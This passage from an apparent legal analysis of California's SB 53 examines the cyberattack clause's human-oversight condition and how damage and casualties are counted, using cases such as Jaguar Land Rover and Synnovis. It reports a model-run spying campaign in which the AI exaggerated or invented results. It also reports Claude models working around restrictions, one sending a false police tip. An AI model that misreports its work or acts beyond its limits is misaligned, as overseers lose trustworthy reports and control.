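The campaign could not have met SB 53's definition in any case, because the law was not yet in force and Anthropic reported no deaths and nothing close to a billion dollars of damage. But it is the best documented example of how the work of an attack is divided between people and a model, so it helps show how the oversight condition would have applied if the harm had been large enough.

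Under the direction reading, the campaign falls outside the clause because people picked the victims and authorised every escalation. Anthropic described them as having "strategic supervisory roles", which a developer's lawyers could cite. Under the control reading, the clause applies because the model made several requests a second at the busiest times, too many for anyone to have assessed each one.

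The 80 to 90 percent figure measures the AI's share of the effort, so it doesn't settle whether human involvement takes the attack outside the laws. The humans' 10 to 20 percent included nearly all the important choices, much as the director of a large building project does a tiny share of the work while directing the whole.

More depends on what a court treats as the "conduct". If it is the whole campaign, humans supervised every major stage. But a court could look only at the stretch between two approvals, when the model chose and carried out many actions by itself. If the damage came from one such stretch, the argument that nobody supervised the relevant conduct becomes much stronger. SB 53 gives no guidance on how finely to divide an attack.

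None of this would have mattered under the earlier California texts. Four to six human decisions in a long operation is a good example of "limited" human oversight, so SB 1047's crime clause would have applied if the harm had been great enough. The July draft of SB 53 would have covered the model's capacity to run such a campaign regardless of human supervision.

### The unintended actions of 2026

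On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

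Fortune and The Business Times described one of the cases. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

Both readings give the same answer here. Anthropic's staff had set the model a task but had not directed it to contact the police, and the two-month delay is strong evidence that nobody was following its actions closely enough to stop them. Records that nobody reads in time do not allow supervision, so Anthropic would be stretching the word "oversight" a long way if it replied that an evaluation qualifies because staff design it and keep records.

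A false tip on a public web form is not a cyberattack under most definitions, and this one did negligible harm because the recipient treated it as spam. The comparison with the spying campaign is still awkward for the clause, because the false tip meets the oversight condition and, on the direction reading, a foreign intelligence operation against about 30 organisations does not. The severity threshold would exclude the false tip, but it cannot bring back a destructive attack that the oversight condition has already excluded.

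### Attacks with a human in charge

On the direction reading, a devastating AI attack falls outside the cyberattack clause if a criminal supervises it. The criminal still faces prosecution under ordinary computer crime law, regardless of SB 53, but the developer may not have to report the attack. For example, a gang might use a frontier model to destroy the records of a national hospital system, with a gang member approving each stage. Even if hundreds of patients died, this clause would not require the developer to report the attack as a catastrophic risk that had materialised. The developer would have to report it only if the incident fitted another part of the law, for example because the model had also escaped its user's control.

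The effect on risk assessment before an attack is smaller. If a developer knows its model can do most of a spying campaign with a few human approvals, it can easily foresee that someone will let the model run with none. The capability is nearly the same, so an honest assessment of unsupervised attacks should reveal much of the danger from supervised ones. It would miss attacks that require both the model and a person, such as when a model can't break into a well-defended network alone but is very effective with an expert correcting it.

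The condition also seems likely to exclude the most capable attackers. A government agency or organised gang attempting a billion-dollar attack has strong reasons to keep control of it, to avoid hitting its own side or revealing itself too early. The 2025 campaign fits this pattern, but a single campaign is weak evidence.

It is also difficult to prove how much a human was involved. A developer that hosts a model can see the instructions its users send, and may be able to tell whether a person was approving each stage of an attack. It cannot see this when the attackers run a downloaded copy of the model on their own machines. Investigators would then have to show from the traces the attackers left behind that no human was meaningfully involved.

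### The case for the narrower wording

Treating unsupervised attacks separately makes sense. The working group that Newsom appointed recommended concentrating on risks that go beyond those of earlier technologies. People have directed destructive cyberattacks with ordinary software for decades, but an attack that a model plans and carries out alone is new. The committee made this argument when it wrote that models able to act with little prompting could commit crimes "in ways that previous technologies could not".

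"Assist" is a very broad word, since nearly any model that can write software can assist in a cyberattack. Security staff use the same abilities to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. If every such model counted as dangerous, companies would produce long, similar risk assessments that told the public little. When a person directs an attack, the law can already hold that person responsible, but an attack that nobody ordered may leave no one to hold responsible.

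These arguments support limiting the kind of assistance the bill covers more than they support excluding assistance altogether. The drafters could have required "expert-level assistance", as they did for weapons, or kept SB 1047's "precise instructions". Either phrase would have excluded ordinary programming help. The severity threshold and the exclusion for publicly accessible information already address much of the coalition's complaint that the bill covered things any software could do. The committee's reason for including cyberattacks in the bill also supports covering assistance. It observed that a large attack once needed a skilled computer scientist and that a frontier model can now write the malicious program, which is a danger whether or not a person supervises the program's use.

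The argument about responsibility is stronger for a law that punishes harm than for one like SB 53, which requires developers to disclose what their models could do. The public has the same interest in knowing that a model makes criminals far more destructive, even if a court could later send those criminals to prison.

### "Meaningful human control" over weapons

Governments have argued over the same adjective, "meaningful", for more than a decade in talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and it soon became common in the talks that began at the United Nations in Geneva in 2014. The United States has preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the wording in its Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons,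 which was first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023.

The disagreement is similar to the one over SB 53. In a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes argued that a person who presses a fire button because a computer signals them to, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any real sense. The control reading relies on the same reasoning. In a 2015 primer for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre warned against setting the standard too high. They pointed out that soldiers have used weapons without perfect, up-to-date knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult. The same objection applies to a rule that requires a human to understand every step of a fast cyberattack.

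In both settings, a stricter meaning of "meaningful" brings more cases under the rule, but the human's role differs. Advocates of meaningful human control over weapons want a commander who can apply the laws of war, call off an unlawful attack and answer for the result, so the commander's presence is a reason to accept the weapon. The person supervising a criminal cyberattack offers no such protection and may make the attack worse. SB 53 does not distinguish between that person and a responsible operator, so supervision by either has the same effect.

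Horowitz and Scharre proposed a more precise standard for meaningful control. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions, have enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and be properly trained to use a weapon that its makers have properly tested. The lawfulness requirement has no equivalent for criminals, but the requirement of informed decisions could carry over to SB 53. That would make the 2025 spying campaign a harder case than the direction reading suggests. Anthropic found that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting login details that did not work. The operators therefore approved each stage of the campaign partly on the basis of false reports from Claude.

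## How damage is counted in money

The victim of a large cyberattack pays to repair its systems, loses sales while they are down and sometimes pays a ransom. Its suppliers and customers may lose money too. SB 1047 counted "damage" of any kind, while SB 53 counts only "damage to, or loss of, property", which may leave out lost sales. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover, the most expensive cyberattack in British history, caused about $2.5 billion in damage by SB 1047's wording, but probably well under $1 billion by SB 53's.

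### The three wordings

The cyberattack clause that the California Legislature passed in 2024 required at least $500 million "of damage", without specifying what had to be damaged. The crime clause beside it used the same measure but separately mentioned "property damage, or property loss". Courts usually presume that different words in one definition have different meanings, so "damage" alone probably also covered other kinds of financial harm. Fortune (2024) described the threshold as property damage above $500 million, which is narrower than the text.

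The July 2025 draft of SB 53 replaced this with more than $1 billion in "damage to rights in money or property". New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, used nearly the same phrase, but with "damages" instead of "damage". The difference could matter because lawyers use "damages" for the compensation a court awards, which can include lost profits.

The enacted text of SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, dropped "rights in money" and defined property as "tangible or intangible property". Software, patents, bank balances and cryptocurrency can therefore count. But the definition uses the word "property" itself, so it doesn't help decide whether something is property.

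It is unclear whether the legislature meant to narrow the count. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used the new wording in its September list of definitions and the old wording 15 pages later, in its explanation of the bill. Its staff may have thought the two wordings meant the same thing, or may have forgotten to update the second passage.

The drafters also removed financial damage from the bill's rule on reporting loss of control over a model. The July draft would have required a developer to report any loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", whatever the amount. The enacted rule covers only death and bodily injury, so a developer would not have to report under it a loss of control that destroyed $900 million of property but hurt nobody.

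### Which losses count

The table gives the most likely result under each wording. No court has interpreted any of them.

| Loss | SB 1047: "damage" | SB 53 in July 2025 and first RAISE Act: "rights in money or property" | SB 53 as enacted: "damage to, or loss of, property" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sales and profits | Yes | Uncertain | Probably not |
| Repairing systems and restoring data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
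| Investigators, lawyers and overtime | Yes | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Ransom paid | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stolen money or cryptocurrency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stolen trade secrets | Yes | Yes, for the value they lose | Yes, for the value they lose |
| Copied personal records | Yes, for the costs that follow | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Fall in share price | Uncertain | Uncertain | No |

Lost sales are the largest cost in many attacks and the hardest to classify. California law often separates lost income from property damage. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's Supreme Court refused to let local businesses sue a gas company for income they lost when a leak drove residents away, because the leak had not damaged the businesses' own property. That decision was about negligence, so it doesn't determine what SB 53 means, but a judge would probably start from the same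 distinction.

Losses from a shutdown could count as a loss of property under SB 53 in two ways. The first is to treat the shutdown as a temporary loss of property. Standard American liability insurance defines property damage to include the loss of use of tangible property that isn't physically harmed, and SB 53 doesn't require a loss to be permanent. A carmaker locked out of its production systems for a month has lost the use of them. The second is to count lost goodwill, the expectation that customers will keep coming back, which the California Civil Code lists among the things a person can own. If customers left for good, the company would have lost intangible property, but a few weeks of missed sales would not be enough.

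SB 53 also requires a liberal interpretation to achieve its purposes, which favours a broad count. But the legislature did not adopt a separate definition of "loss" like the one in the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which expressly covers lost revenue and the cost of responding to an attack. The narrower reading of SB 53 therefore seems slightly more likely.

Some recovery costs are easier to count. Repair cost is a common measure of damage, so the cost of restoring wiped files or rebuilding a disabled network should count. Fees for investigators and lawyers are less certain to count, because they result from the attack but do not pay for repairs.

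A ransom counts toward the total once the victim pays it, since money is property. A refused demand adds nothing, however large.

Damage from data theft is difficult to count because the owner normally still has the data. A trade secret loses value when a competitor learns it, so its theft damages intangible property. When thieves copy medical records, the patients lose privacy and the hospital has to pay for notices and legal advice, but it is hard to identify any property that has lost value.

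### The exclusion for lost equity value

SB 53 does not count "loss of value of equity" as damage to property or loss of it. The value of a company's shares can fall by billions of dollars after an attack. The fall partly reflects the repair bills and lost profits that investors expect, so including it would count some losses twice. Share prices also change for unrelated reasons, which would be difficult to separate from the effect of the attack.

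The committee listed the exclusion among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Its summary describes an exemption for "risks that would result in loss of the value of equity", which is much broader than the act's text. The act leaves only the fall in share value out of the total, so an attack that destroys $2 billion of property still exceeds the threshold even if the victim's shares also collapse.

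The exclusion doesn't clearly cover other market losses. "Equity" ordinarily means an ownership interest in a company, so the term probably doesn't include bonds or most cryptocurrencies. If an attack on an exchange caused the price of Bitcoin to fall by 5 percent, every holder's intangible property would be worth less, although the attackers never touched it. A developer would argue that a lower price isn't damage, but a court might infer from the express exclusion of equity that the legislature expected other losses in value to count. Holders of a widely held asset can easily lose more than $1 billion in total from a small fall in its price.

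### The reasons for $500 million and $1 billion

Neither figure appears to rest on a published calculation. The $500 million figure was already in the version of SB 1047 that the California Senate Judiciary Committee considered in April 2024, and the committee's summary of the bill does not explain the amount.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection came closest to giving a reason for $1 billion when it wrote in its July 2025 analysis that, with this "high threshold", "only the most dire situations are captured". That explains why the legislature wanted a large number, but it would justify $700 million or $3 billion equally well. The September analysis omits this remark from the corresponding passage. New York's bill had the same figure and almost the same phrase, so it is weak evidence that the two legislatures chose $1 billion independently.

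### Inflation

SB 1047 would have adjusted its $500 million damage threshold every year from 2026 in line with California's consumer price index, rounded to the nearest $100. SB 53 has no such rule. Its annual review covers the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers but not the $1 billion harm threshold.

At 3 percent inflation, the value of $1 billion after ten years, in 2025 dollars, is:

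> $1,000,000,000 ÷ 1.03^10 ≈ $744 million

The real value of SB 53's $1 billion threshold would therefore fall by about a quarter by 2035, and the figure would have to rise to about $1.34 billion to keep its 2025 value. SB 1047's $500 million threshold, which was indexed to inflation, would have reached about $672 million by then, so SB 53's threshold would go from twice as high as SB 1047's to about one and a half times as high. After roughly 23 years, SB 53's $1 billion would be worth $500 million in 2025 money.

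Inflation gradually makes the law stricter, because less serious attacks come to exceed the threshold. Some legislators might welcome that, particularly if they think the original figure was too high, but the rate of change would depend on the economy, not on AI. The committee quoted a passage in which the Joint California Policy Working Group recommended ways to update "specific quantitative values" as technology and society change, although the group was discussing which models to regulate.

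### Jaguar Land Rover

In late August 2025, a cyberattack hit Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), a British carmaker owned by Tata Motors. JLR shut down its systems, and its British factories stopped production for about five weeks. No public evidence shows that an AI model carried out the attack unsupervised, so the case is useful only as a test of how each law would count the financial damage.

The best-known estimate comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British non-profit that measures the cost of major cyber incidents. It estimated that the JLR attack cost the UK £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and found that the attack affected more than 5,000 organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* converts the £1.9 billion estimate to $2.55 billion. At the same exchange rate, the range is about $2.1 billion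 to $2.8 billion.

The centre rates incidents on a five-point scale inspired by the one for hurricanes. Infosecurity Magazine's *New UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Introduces 'Richter Scale' for Cyber-Attacks* explains that the rating depends on how many organisations lost at least £1,000 in their UK operations, and on how much they lost altogether. According to Assured (2025), the total includes:

- business interruption
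- restoring data and responding to the incident
- extortion and transfers of funds
- effects on other businesses further down the chain

This is close to SB 1047's plain "damage" and much wider than property.

The centre modelled JLR's loss before the company had recovered, so the estimate depended on when production would return to normal. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* reports that the centre assumed this might take until January 2026, based on how long JLR took to restart after the first Covid-19 lockdown. The cost would have been higher if the attack had seriously affected the computers that run the factory machinery. ITPro's *Former NCSC head says the Jaguar Land Rover attack* notes that the figure leaves out any ransom. The centre found no evidence that the attackers had demanded one.

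The centre attributed the "vast majority" of the loss to lost output at JLR and its suppliers. NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025), a newsletter item from a trade association for car dealers, puts the weekly loss at about 5,000 vehicles not built and £108 million in fixed costs and missed profits. Over five weeks, that comes to £540 million (about $725 million). The slow restart and the losses of other firms account for most of the rest. The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* (2025) reports that JLR itself bore more than half of the total, or at least £950 million (about $1.3 billion).

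The costs of repair and response were much smaller. JLR recorded £196 million (about $263 million) of exceptional costs from the attack in its accounts for July to September 2025, though some of that may not have been for repair.

| Wording | What counts | Approximate total | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047: "damage" | The whole estimate | $2.1 billion to $2.8 billion | Yes, more than four times over |
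| "Rights in money or property", if it includes lost profits | Most or all of the estimate | Up to $2.8 billion | Yes |
| "Rights in money or property", if it does not | Repairs and some other direct costs | Well under $1 billion | No |
| SB 53, if loss of use counts | JLR's repairs and its own lost output, but not its suppliers' | From about $725 million to $1.3 billion or more | Depends on the slow restart |
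| SB 53, if loss of use does not count | Repairs and restored data | Well under $1 billion | No |

The last result doesn't require an exact breakdown of the loss. For the loss to reach $1 billion without lost output, the other costs would have to make up about 39 percent of the centre's main estimate. That is hard to reconcile with the centre's finding that lost output caused the vast majority of the loss.

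JLR, in the fourth row, is the closest case. It lost the use of its own systems, but its suppliers' machines still worked and only lacked orders to fill, so the suppliers' losses are harder to describe as losses of property. Losses from the five weeks of closure alone are below $1 billion. The total exceeds $1 billion only if a court also counts losses from the months when JLR was making cars again, but fewer than usual.

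The change from "damage" to "property" matters more for this attack than the increase from $500 million to $1 billion. The loss exceeds both figures under the old wording, but probably neither under the narrow reading of the new wording.

These totals cover only British losses. InternetUA's *Найдорожча кібератака в історії Британії* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that factories in Brazil, China, India and Slovakia also stopped work. SB 53 counts damage to property anywhere, so a full calculation would have to include any damage in those countries.

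### Change Healthcare and Binance

In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a medical claims processor owned by the American insurer UnitedHealth. UnitedHealth put the cost for that year at about $3.1 billion, including roughly $2.2 billion for its direct response and the rest for disruption to its business. It also paid a $22 million ransom.

The total is far above SB 1047's $500 million. Under SB 53, the ransom and the cost of restoring the company's systems both count. But UnitedHealth's response costs also included extra medical spending while it suspended some of its checks on care, and that spending is not damage to property. The attack exceeds SB 53's threshold only if more than about $1 billion of its costs were for repairs or other property losses, or if a court counts loss of use.

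The attack also delayed payments to doctors and hospitals across the country. Leiserson (2025) notes in *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* that the federal agency for Medicare and Medicaid paid doctors early to relieve the shortage of cash. An unpaid claim is a right to money, so the July draft of SB 53 fits this harm better than the enacted text does. But even under the draft, a doctor who was eventually paid in full would have lost only the cost of the delay.

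The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 is a simpler case. The Record (November 2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft...*, reported that hackers took about $6.3 billion and that the FBI blamed North Korea. Cryptocurrency is intangible property, and stealing it is plainly a loss of property. The amount is more than six times SB 53's figure and exceeds the threshold under every wording compared here, although human direction of the theft might still take it outside the cyberattack clause. The main uncertainty about the amount is how to value the coins, since their price changes daily and investigators may recover some of them.

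A theft of $1.1 billion thus exceeds SB 53's threshold more clearly than a shutdown that costs thousands of businesses $2.5 billion. This ranking is hard to defend if the aim is to identify the attacks that harm the public most, but stolen money is much easier to count.

### Why estimates differ and how long they take

Estimates for the same attack often measure different things. InternetUA's summary puts the cost to JLR itself at about $350 million, while the Cyber Monitoring Centre's estimate implies more than $1.2 billion. The lower figure may cover mainly the bills that followed the attack, while the higher one includes lost output. Analysts cited by teiss also estimated that JLR was losing about £50 million a week, less than half the centre's figure of £108 million.

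Damage estimates differ greatly depending on whether they count lost revenue or lost profit. In June 2025, the centre estimated that attacks on two British retailers, Marks & Spencer and Co-op, cost £270 million to £440 million in total. In May, Marks & Spencer had estimated its loss at about £300 million. Co-op later reported £206 million in lost revenue but only an £80 million effect on its half-year profit. Adding Co-op's profit figure to Marks & Spencer's estimate gives about £380 million, which is within the centre's range, while adding its revenue figure gives about £506 million, which is above it.

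Some losses also shrink or grow over time. The centre expected JLR to build extra cars for a short period in 2026, so some of the missing production was only delayed. But Ilia Kolochenko, head of the security company ImmuniWeb, told Infosecurity Magazine that the £1.9 billion might be a small fraction of the true loss if competitors abroad exploited stolen trade secrets. That is possible, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably.

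Outsiders have little information to resolve these differences. Leiserson points out that victims and the firms that help them have the most data and no incentive to share it. The centre's independence from the victims is therefore valuable, although the insurance industry funds it and has its own interest in how people measure cyber losses. *JLR's Smyth reflects on last year's cyber crisis* (O'Hanlon, 2026), published in December 2026, more than a year after the attack, still called it a £2 billion crisis. That is close to the centre's first estimate, but may be that estimate rounded up.

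The centre aims to assess an incident within 30 days but took about seven weeks for JLR. UnitedHealth reported its final figure 11 months after the attack. In April 2024 it expected the attack to cost at most $1.6 billion that year. It raised its estimate to as much as $2.45 billion in July and about $2.9 billion in October, and reported the final $3.1 billion in January 2025.

SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. When an incident qualifies only because of the money lost, the act doesn't specify whether the 15 days start when the developer learns of the attack or when it learns that the damage has passed $1 billion. On the second reading, a developer could wait months for a reliable estimate without breaking the law. A cautious developer would report early, but would have to guess the total damage.

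## How deaths and serious injuries are counted

A cyberattack that destroys little property can still reach SB 53's severity threshold if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Deaths from cyberattacks can be hard to count because the attacks mostly kill indirectly, by delaying medical care or cutting off a service, and it is often impossible to tell which victims would have died anyway.

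### From "mass casualties" to 50 people

The California Legislature used "mass casualties" three times in SB 1047's definition of critical harm without saying how many people it meant, so developers would have had to guess. "Casualties" ordinarily covers the injured as well as the dead. Emergency services call an event a mass casulty incident when it produces more patients than local ambulances and hospitals can handle, which in a small town might be a dozen. A court would probably have required more casualties than that, because the bill used the same phrase for attacks with nuclear weapons and treated $500 million of damage as an alternative.

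New York's legislature replaced the phrase with a number. The RAISE Act as first passed required the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, as Hunton notes. California's July 2025 draft of SB 53 required "more than 100", so 100 victims would have been enough in New York but not in California. The enacted text of SB 53, which New York and Illinois later copied, requires more than 50. California published no reason for halving the figure.

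Deaths and serious injuries count toward one total. An attack that killed five people and seriously injured 46 would qualify, and so would one that seriously injured 51 and killed nobody. Summaries often leave out the injuries, as the September 2025 synopsis of SB 53 did. The synopsis in the July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already omitted them, mentioning only "more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage". Anyone who relied on either synopsis would conclude that an attack that permanently disabled 300 people fell below the casualty threshold.

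AGORA's copy of SB 53 does not define "serious injury". Elsewhere, the act requires developers to report a loss of control that causes "bodily injury" of any severity, and to alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of "serious physical injury". Because the drafters included "physical" in the 24-hour rule but not in the severity threshold, a lawyer could argue that the threshold includes severe psychological harm, for instance to patients whose psychiatric records an attacker publishes. On that reading, a single data theft might injure more than 50 people without physically harming any of them.

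SB 1047's crime clause used "great bodily injury", which California's Penal Code defines as a significant or substantial physical injury. Instead of that established term, SB 53 uses "serious injury", which could mean anything from a broken arm to lasting disability.

### How a cyberattack harms patients

Most of the evidence on deaths from cyberattacks comes from hospitals. Ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays, can cut doctors off from medical records, scans and laboratory results. Hospitals then postpone operations and send ambulances elsewhere, which shifts some of the danger to nearby hospitals. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) covers 19,857 visits to two emergency departments near a health system that was under attack for a month. Ambulance arrivals and waiting times rose,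 and more patients left without being seen.

A longer wait for care seriously harms some patients but leaves most unharmed. Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries and found that people with strokes, cardiac arrests and major injuries were especially vulnerable, because minutes or hours decide their outcome. The review also covers patients who depend on digital systems and can decline quickly, such as those with cancer or diabetes. Straw and colleagues identified 316 kinds of harm from the studies and from Reddit posts. They could not combine the findings into one estimate of deaths or injuries, because some studies measured survival, others counted cancelled appointments and others contained only patients' stories.

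Attacks also make deaths and injuries harder to count. Straw and colleagues note that staff may feel unable to speak out or not know where to report harm, and that the electronic reporting system may itself be down.

### Deaths inferred from statistics

*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), by three University of Minnesota researchers, is the main attempt to measure deaths across many attacks. The researchers linked a database of ransomware attacks to payment records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. An earlier manuscript of the study with the same title (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) identifies 74 attacks that hit 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

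The researchers concentrated on patients who were already in hospital when staff discovered the attack. Patients who arrived later might have differed from the usual ones, because the hospital was turning ambulances away. The comparison had two steps:

1. They compared the patients caught by the attack with patients whom the same hospital had discharged in the previous five weeks. The first group tends to be sicker, since a long stay is more likely to overlap with any given date.
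2. They made the same comparison at hospitals in the same state, but in a different local market, that had not been attacked. Subtracting the second difference from the first removes the effect of being sicker and leaves an estimate of what the attack did.

Neprash and colleagues report in the appendix to the published study that the attacks raised the in-hospital death rate by 1.27 percentage points. The average rate was 3.74 percent, so this is an increase of about 34 percent. When they used hospitals that were attacked later as the comparison, the increase was 1.40 points, or 38 percent. The finding that deaths rose is fairly secure, but the size of the increase is uncertain, since the standard error of the first estimate implies a range of roughly 0.4 to 2.1 points.

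The manuscript's figures were weaker. McGlave and colleagues first estimated an increase of 0.77 percentage points, about 21 percent, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Their second comparison gave 36 percent. They found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge, possibly because some of the patients who died in hospital would have died within weeks anyway. The effect was larger, at 36 to 55 percent, in the 31 attacks where news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care. Among Black patients it was 62 to 73 percent.

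These percentages represent a small number of deaths. According to the security vendor Paubox, an earlier working version of the study estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The study covered 74 attacks, so the average was less than one death per attack. The number of Medicare patients killed by ransomware in American hospitals over six years may therefore be close to SB 53's threshold of 50 people for a single incident.

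The published estimate also gives a rough idea of how large an attack would have to be:

> 51 deaths ÷ 0.0127 ≈ 4,000 patients in hospital when the attack begins

The average attacked hospital admitted 3,334 Medicare patients in 2019, or about 64 a week. If patients stayed a week on average, the attack would have to hit about 63 such hospitals at once, and more if stays were shorter. The largest attack in the data hit 22 hospitals.

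This calculation understates the total harm, perhaps by a lot. It leaves out younger patients, people who arrived after the attack began and everyone who survived with a serious injury. It also leaves out neighbouring hospitals, where the evidence is mixed. Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths there, but Straw and colleagues cite a study in which the share of cardiac arrest patients who survived with good brain function fell from 40 percent to 4.5 percent at hospitals near an attack. Cardiac arrests are rare enough that even a large fall in survival might not noticeably change a hospital's overall death rate. A patient who survives a cardiac arrest with severe brain damage would surely count as seriously injured.

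### Deaths traced to named patients

In June 2024 a Russian criminal gang attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals. NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack* reports that the two worst-affected hospital groups postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. Laboratories could not match donated blood to individual patients, so the hospitals had to rely on type O.

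One patient's death has been officially linked to the NHS cyberattack. King's College Hospital's management told Infosecurity Magazine (*Patient Death Linked to NHS Cyber-Attack*) that an investigation had found several factors that contributed to the death, including a long wait for a blood test result. The Independent reported that health officials had also confirmed that 170 patients were harmed.

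Like the Jaguar Land Rover attack, the Synnovis attack is useful only as a test of the wording. It falls 50 people short of SB 53's threshold if only confirmed deaths count, but reaches more than three times the threshold if all 170 harmed patients are included. The result depends on how many of those patients suffered a "serious injury", which the act does not define.

The Düsseldorf case of 2020 initially looked stronger. On 10 September ransomware disabled systems at the city's university hospital, which could no longer take emergency patients. An ambulance took a critically ill woman to Wuppertal instead, and The Local reported that this delayed her treatment by an hour. She died shortly afterwards. Hackett (2020) reported that she was 78 and had an aneurysm, and that prosecutors had opened an investigation into negligent homicide.

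The investigators consulted doctors, ordered an autopsy and reconstructed events minute by minute, but could not establish that the attack had caused her death. Schneier on Security's *On That Dusseldorf Hospital Ransomware Attack and the Resultant Death* (2020) quotes the prosecutor, Markus Hartmann, who told Wired that "The delay was of no relevance to the final outcome". He believed she would have died whichever hospital admitted her.

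The two inquiries reached different results partly because they used different tests. The London review looked for anything that had contributed to the death, so that the hospital could learn from it. The German prosecutors had to ask whether the woman would have lived without the delay. A court applying SB 53 might count many more victims under the first test than under the second, although the law of causation determines which one applies.

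Courts do not always decide whether a cyberattack caused a death. In 2019 an attack locked an Alabama hospital out of its computers for eight days. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* describes a lawsuit alleging that staff therefore missed signs on a fetal heart monitor that would have led to a caesarean section. The baby suffered severe brain damage and died nine months later. The parties have since settled without a judgment on whether the attack was the cause. SB 53 does not limit how long after an attack a death can still count, so an attack's death toll could keep rising for months.

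### Which deaths the laws seem to need

SB 53 refers to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". The natural reading is that an attack must have killed or seriously injured at least 51 particular people, though the law doesn't require anyone to name them. Courts normally decide separately for each person whether an attack killed or seriously injured them.

Statistical evidence fits that approach badly. Suppose an attack hits a very large hospital chain, and 201 patients die where doctors would have expected 150. Those 51 extra deaths are a 34 percent increase, the same as the published estimate. But the probability that the attack caused any particular one of the 201 deaths is only about a quarter (51 ÷ 201). American civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not. If nothing else distinguishes the patients, every individual claim fails, and the official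 count is zero even though the attack probably killed 51 people. The attack would have to more than double the death rate before the statistics alone could prove a typical case.

Medical records can improve on this, as they did in London and Düsseldorf. They might show that 30 of the 201 patients had missed a drug they urgently needed. Investigators would then have good evidence linking 30 deaths to the attack, which is still below the threshold, and a statistical estimate above it.

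A court could avoid this result by accepting proof that more than 50 people died, without requiring the victims to be identified. The act's wording allows this reading, and its instruction to interpret it liberally supports it. The reading would also suit the act's purpose, because the count determines whether a developer must report an incident and doesn't affect any victim's compensation. But developers can't rely on a court agreeing, and a developer that prefers not to report has a reasonable argument for the stricter reading.

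Deaths and serious injuries are fairly easy to count when a model or an attack harms people directly. If someone remotely opened a dam's gates, for example, investigators could count the people who drowned.

### The exchange rate between people and money

The definition is met by either death or serious injury to 50 people or $1 billion in damage, which implies that the two are equivalent. The legislatures never said they were, and the figures may reflect two separate ideas of a catastrophe.

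| Text | Money | People | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as passed | $500 million | "Mass casualties" | Cannot be calculated |
| RAISE Act as first passed | $1 billion | 100 | $10 million |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | $1 billion | 100 | $10 million |
| SB 53 as enacted, and the later New York and Illinois texts | $1 billion | 50 | $20 million |

California halved the number of people but kept the dollar amount the same, which doubled the implied value of each victim to $20 million. Inflation will slowly reverse this increase. At 3 percent a year, $20 million in 2035 will be worth about $14.9 million in 2025 dollars.

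Federal agencies also assign a dollar value to deaths, called the value of a statistical life, when they weigh a safety rule's costs against its benefits. Economists derive it from what people will pay, or give up in wages, to avoid small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $40 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of death, they would together pay $4 million to prevent one expected death, which is the value of a statistical life for that group. SB 53's thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage are equivalent only if an agency's value is $20 million. If the value is lower, SB 53 is stricter about deaths than about property. The matching value for New York's original text was $10 million.

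The comparison is rough. Agencies normally value an injury at a fraction of a death, while SB 53 counts a serious injury and a death equally. Agencies also revise their figures as prices and incomes rise, but the figures in SB 53 are fixed. An attack that destroys $1 billion of property could also cost the economy far more once lost business is included.

SB 53 counts casualties and property damage separately, whereas an agency's cost-benefit analysis would add them together. An attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall below both of the law's thresholds, even though the total harm would be $1.7 billion if each death were valued at $20 million.

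## When harm comes from a single incident and from the model

Harm counts toward SB 53's severity threshold only if it arises from "a single incident" and the developer's work on the model contributes materially to it. Either condition can exclude an attack that does far more than $1 billion of damage. If an AI system steals $1 million from each of 2,000 firms, the losses total $2 billion, but a court that treats each theft as a separate incident would count only $1 million per incident.

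### How the grouping phrase changed

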